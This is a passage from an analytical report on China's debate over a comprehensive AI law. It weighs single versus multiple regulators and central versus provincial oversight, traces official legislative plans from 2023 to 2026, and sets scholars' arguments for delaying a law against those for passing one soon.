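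This draws finer distinctions than a list of dangerous products, because the same model can be acceptable for one job and unacceptable for another. But it may not mean less work for companies. Four levels of ability, four of maturity and three of impact make 48 combinations, and Sun admits that the team still has to work out how to test maturity and how large a gap counts as a mismatch. The draft also requires an assessment of the particular version, use and setting, and a new one when the system or task changes. Because developers update chatbots often, a small company could replace a few duplicated filings with a continuous series of assessments unless minor updates are exempt.

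The chatbot might even count as high-impact. The draft presumes that a task is high-impact if it affects matters such as health, education or major property interests, or if it may significantly affect large numbers of people. A popular news feed could meet the second test even if no single recommendation mattered much.

### One regulator or several

The case for a single regulator is strongest when one model has many uses. Suppose a bank, a hospital and a school all adopt the same chatbot. Under the Scholars' Draft, the department responsible for each could write its own rules and organise its own risk assessment. The developer might then have to prove three times that the model resists manipulation, whereas a National AI Office could test this once.

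Companies would also know more clearly whom to contact. The Scholars' Draft tells them to report a major incident to "the main oversight department for AI", but Article 59 uses that name for all the relevant departments together. The draft's coordinating mechanism would help write common standards, but its listed tasks don't include settling disputes between departments. The Model Law gives its Office more authority. Other departments keep their own responsibilities, but if a state body neglects its duties under the law, the Office can order it to correct the failure.

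A single office would lack knowledge of individual industries. A health regulator is better placed to judge how often a system can safely get a dose wrong, and a financial regulator understands what happens when many banks rely on the same model. An AI office could hire specialists or consult the ministries, but if it had to do so for every serious decision, much of the promised simplicity would disappear.

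The CAC is the obvious third candidate because it already runs the filing systems and coordinates the protection of personal data. Giving it the job would be quicker than building a new agency. But its experience is mainly with online content and data, not with physical systems such as factory robots. The final generative AI measures, which it issued with six other bodies, were also milder than its own draft. Those bodies may have moderated the rules, but this is only one case.

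Liu attributes hurried rules to regulators' fear of blame, which further complicates the choice between one regulator and several. Having several means that more regulators have this reason to write rules, but an excessive rule from a single regulator would reach the whole economy. The Model Law contains some of the limits on discretion that Liu asks for in general terms. Its Office must set proportionate fines, establish enforcement procedures, and publish a list of minor violations that it will not punish. These limits would be just as useful if several departments shared the work.

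Dividing the work between a central body and the authorities for each industry looks better than leaving it all to either. The central body could test the properties of a model that matter in every industry, such as its reliability and resistance to attack, and the industry authorities could decide what the model may be used for. The Scholars' Draft already provides for a common evaluation platform with shared standards and test data. Sun's distinction between a system's maturity and the impact of its task would also fit this division. However, the industry authorities would have to accept the central body's results, or the developer would again face three tests.

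The law would also have to divide power between Beijing and the provinces. Xu and Zhang say one of the main flaws of current law is that it does not clearly identify a regulator. They want central and local authorities to supervise AI together, with other parties taking part. Both earlier drafts give local authorities a role. The Model Law provides for AI departments in the provinces and larger cities, and the Scholars' Draft includes authorities down to county level.

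Local supervision makes sense for delivery robots, whose risks depend on the streets they use. It is riskier for the chatbot, which people all over the country can use. The company deals mainly with its local regulator, whose officials have reason to be lenient with an employer they want to keep. For services like this, the central regulator would need to set the standard and be able to overrule a province that didn't apply it.

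## What part have his articles played in the legislative debate?

Liu's articles have played no visible part in the debate over an AI law. No article by him on the subject has been found, nor has any use of his work by a legislative body. Other scholars cite him for his work on proportionality.

### Who cites Liu, and for what

Mei Yang cites Liu on reviewing a measure's aim, and Ye Huicheng cites him on cost-benefit analysis. Both disagree with parts of his account of proportionality, and neither is writing about an AI law.

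Scholars who do write about a comprehensive AI law rely on work by people other than Liu. Wang Yi's 2026 survey of the dispute over AI legislation does not cite Liu. Wang borrows a liability scheme from Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. While a system is being designed, the law would presume the developer at fault unless it proved otherwise. Once the system served the public, the operator would mostly be liable even without fault. Wang also follows Lin Huanmin, who wrote *The basic path of AI legislation*, in proposing that companies file their algorithms after launch, because filing beforehand can become a disguised form of approval.

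Xu Wei and Zhang Limei don't cite Liu Quan either, even though his 2022 article is about inclusive and prudent regulation, a policy that matters to their subject. On that policy, they cite a 2024 article by Qi Yudong and Liu Jian to support a point about companies capturing their regulators. That article is specifically about the AI industry, so it was a natural choice over a broader one on the digital economy.

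Liu is not known to have been invited to advise on an AI law. He was not among the eight contributors to the 2024 symposium on the subject, and in July 2026 *Legal Daily* interviewed two other experts, Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, about the legislative plans. He may still have contributed through a closed meeting, a delegate's proposal or comments on an expert draft.

The phrase "inclusive and prudent" was already official language when Liu studied it, so its use in the 2023 generative AI measures is not a sign of his influence. Zhi also recommends inclusive and prudent regulation in his *Legal Daily* interview, without mentioning Liu. Better evidence would be a drafter's note naming Liu, or a provision that follows one of his own proposals, such as a duty to calculate the ratio of benefit to damage before restricting a technology, but neither has surfaced.

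### The official plans, 2023 to 2026

Two kinds of yearly plan show how far the government has got with AI legislation. The State Council's plan lists the bills it intends to prepare, and the National People's Congress (NPC) Standing Committee's plan lists bills it may review. The Standing Committee also adopts a plan for each five-year term. Xu and Zhang describe the entries for 2023 and 2024, *Legal Daily* quotes both plans for 2026, and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* confirms that AI legislation was in the NPC's plan for 2025.

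| Date | Plan | What it says about AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | State Council, 2023 | Prepare to submit a draft AI law to the Standing Committee |
| September 2023 | Standing Committee, five-year plan | Does not mention an AI law |
| May 2024 | State Council, 2024 | Again lists a draft AI law for submission |
| 2025 | NPC, 2025 | Includes AI legislation |
| 11 May 2026 | State Council, 2026 | Improve AI governance and speed up comprehensive legislation on AI's healthy development |
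| 11 May 2026 | Standing Committee, 2026 | The bodies concerned should promptly research and draft legislation on matters such as AI's healthy development, for review as circumstances allow |

The 2026 plans give only a subject for legislation, whereas the 2023 and 2024 plans named a particular statute. "Comprehensive legislation" probably means a single broad law, but the Standing Committee's wording, "legislative projects", would also cover several narrower ones. The State Council's plan separately calls for legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, network security, supply chains and important uses of AI.

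A law may not be close, despite the words "speed up". The State Council listed a draft AI law two years in a row, but no official draft appeared publicly. The Standing Committee has also not committed to a date. Zhi places the item in the preparatory category, which is for bills that may come up for review if the work is ready.

Other officials have sounded more eager in 2026. At the NPC's annual session in the spring, the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up its study of legislation on AI and other fields this year. In the autumn, Yang Xiangbin, a justice ministry official, told a conference on international commercial law that China should advance AI-related legislation, the Beijing News reported in *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法* (2026).

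The planning ministry then made its statement on 3 November through a speaker Caixin identifies as Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the ministry's department for innovation and high technology. Wang said the government would first review what China has learned from governing AI, and that the basic, comprehensive legislation would form the main framework for other AI rules. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems, but did not say when a bill would be ready.

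According to Legal 500, no official draft had been published by mid-2026, and Caixin's report on the November statement does not mention one. The Standing Committee normally publishes a bill for comment for at least 30 days after its first review, so the public would usually see a draft well before it became law.

Scholars have also used the official press to push for a law. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) reports that Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice president of the China University of Political Science and Law, called in *Legal Daily* in December 2025 for progress on AI legislation. Shi wrote of AI's "healthy development", a phrase that also appears in the 2026 plans. The phrase is stock official language, so the overlap does not show that the drafters took it from Shi. Shi has taken a public position on the bill, but Liu has not been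 found to have done so.

### The case for waiting

Mei Xiaying, of the University of International Business and Economics, argues in *人工智能立法的基本问题* ("Fundamental issues of AI legislation", 2025) that the time is not yet fully ripe for a unified law, because lawmakers are still changing how they think about the subject and law can respond to technology only partly and after a delay. Mei also argues that a unified law for a new field should contain something new and be coherent as a system. Mei thinks that an AI law would need to be built on two ideas, deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between people and machines, and that neither is ready.

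Nobody can fully explain how a deep-learning system reaches its results. Mei Xiaying concludes that legal demands for transparency, accountability and explanation will not be coherent until researchers open this "black box". This is the most serious reason for delaying the law, because a statute that demanded the impossible would either go unenforced or make every developer an offender. But waiting for researchers to solve the problem could postpone the law indefinitely.

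Wang Yi has a good answer to Mei Xiaying's objection. People who are refused a loan need a plain-language account of which data and factors counted against them, and a way to challenge the decision, but not an explanation of how the model works. Wang would require fuller explanations for medical diagnosis, sentencing and credit than for shopping recommendations. A legislature could write such a duty now, but it would not guarantee that the explanation matched what happened inside the model. Mei's objection therefore still applies where the accuracy of the explanation matters, as it does in sentencing.

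Zhi's case for waiting depends less on the science. He wants separate rules first and a unified law once lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the existing rules work in practice. In the meantime, lawmakers would learn from court cases and local experiments.

Legislators can now draw on far more court rulings than they could have in 2023. Legal 500 describes several on whether an AI-generated image can have copyright. The Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright where the user had exercised enough creative control, for instance by designing prompts and adjusting settings. Courts in Suzhou and Shanghai asked much the same question but refused copyright where they found too little human contribution. In a case about the character Ultraman, a Hangzhou court held that an AI platform may share liability for infringement if it profits from the infringement and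 fails to take reasonable precautions.

Regulators are also enforcing the agency rules without waiting for a comprehensive law. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against AI services that had skipped the required filings, failed to label content or spread false information, and in June it opened a platform for public complaints.

Zhi's three conditions are hard to apply, however, because he gives no way of telling when lawmakers understand enough. His priorities for the next three to five years also include clearer liability for developers, providers and users. Clarifying liability requires a statute, so the legislature would have to act fairly soon even if it did not pass a unified law.

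### The case for a law soon

Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, wants a basic AI law drafted faster because of what AI can now do. In a speech on 20 September 2026, which *China Science Daily* reported in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* ("Experts discuss legal problems of the AI era"), Li argued that AI no longer just processes information but increasingly acts in the world through agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Li wants rules on how to identify agents, what they have authority to do, how to record their actions and how to control them.

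If a company's AI purchasing agent ordered 1,000 printers instead of ten, a court would need to know whether the company had authorised an order of that size, whether the seller should have noticed the mistake, and whether the developer could have prevented it. Records of the agent's identity and permissions would help answer all three questions. Agents may buy, sell and sign contracts in many industries, so a common set of rules has advantages over separate ones for banks, shops and hospitals.

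This is a strong argument for legislation on agents, but not necessarily for a law on all AI. China introduced some rules on agents in 2026, according to Legal 500. The legislature could add a short statute on agents' authority and liability, and leave the rest for later.

Separate rules can overlap, which is Wang Yi's reason for wanting a single law. They can also define the same term differently and give officials room for selective enforcement. These problems grow while the legislature waits. Since the State Council first listed a draft AI law in June 2023, agencies have issued at least five more sets of AI rules, including one on ethics reviews, and have consulted on another for digital virtual humans. Any future law will have to fit with all of them.

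An early law could still go out of date. Xu and Zhang give the example of self-driving cars, which a legislature might reasonably class as high-risk today, but that label could hold the technology back once the cars and roads had become safer. They would let regulators lower the classification over time. Wang would limit the statute to basic and fairly abstract duties, such as bans on discrimination and the misuse of data, which should not need changing with each new model. Both solutions make early legislation safer, although abstract duties raise Zhi's worry about empty principles again.

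Dai Xin does not clearly belong to either side. Besides the two frameworks on values and decision-making, Dai wants the law to set a minimum level of safety, leave companies some room for trial and error, and give them a clear path to compliance. These proposals mainly concern what the law should contain, but lawmakers could pass a framework of this kind sooner than a detailed code because they would not have to settle every question about the technology first.

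Most of these scholars accept a unified law eventually, so the two sides are closer than the word "timing" suggests. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang Linghan (2026) defends China's quick, targeted rules because they respond to harms that regulators can observe, and describes them as steps towards a more comprehensive law. Zhang also helped write the Scholars' Draft, and so evidently sees no conflict between gradual rules and work on a statute.

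### Where Liu would stand

Liu takes no position in his known writings on when China should pass an AI law. In 2022 he advised holding back while nobody can tell how a new business will develop, which is closest to Zhi's view. But he was writing about the digital economy in general, before China had rules on generative AI, and regulators now know much more about some AI services.

If lawmakers applied Liu's advice today, they would probably treat different kinds of AI differently. The case for further delay is fairly weak for recommendation algorithms and public chatbots, which regulators have supervised for years. Agents are newer and harder to predict, which would favour waiting. Li Shuguang sees their novelty as a reason not to wait, because agents can act before anyone has settled who is responsible for them. Liu's article leaves some room for this view, since the policy he studied allows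 strict early rules where the potential risk is large.
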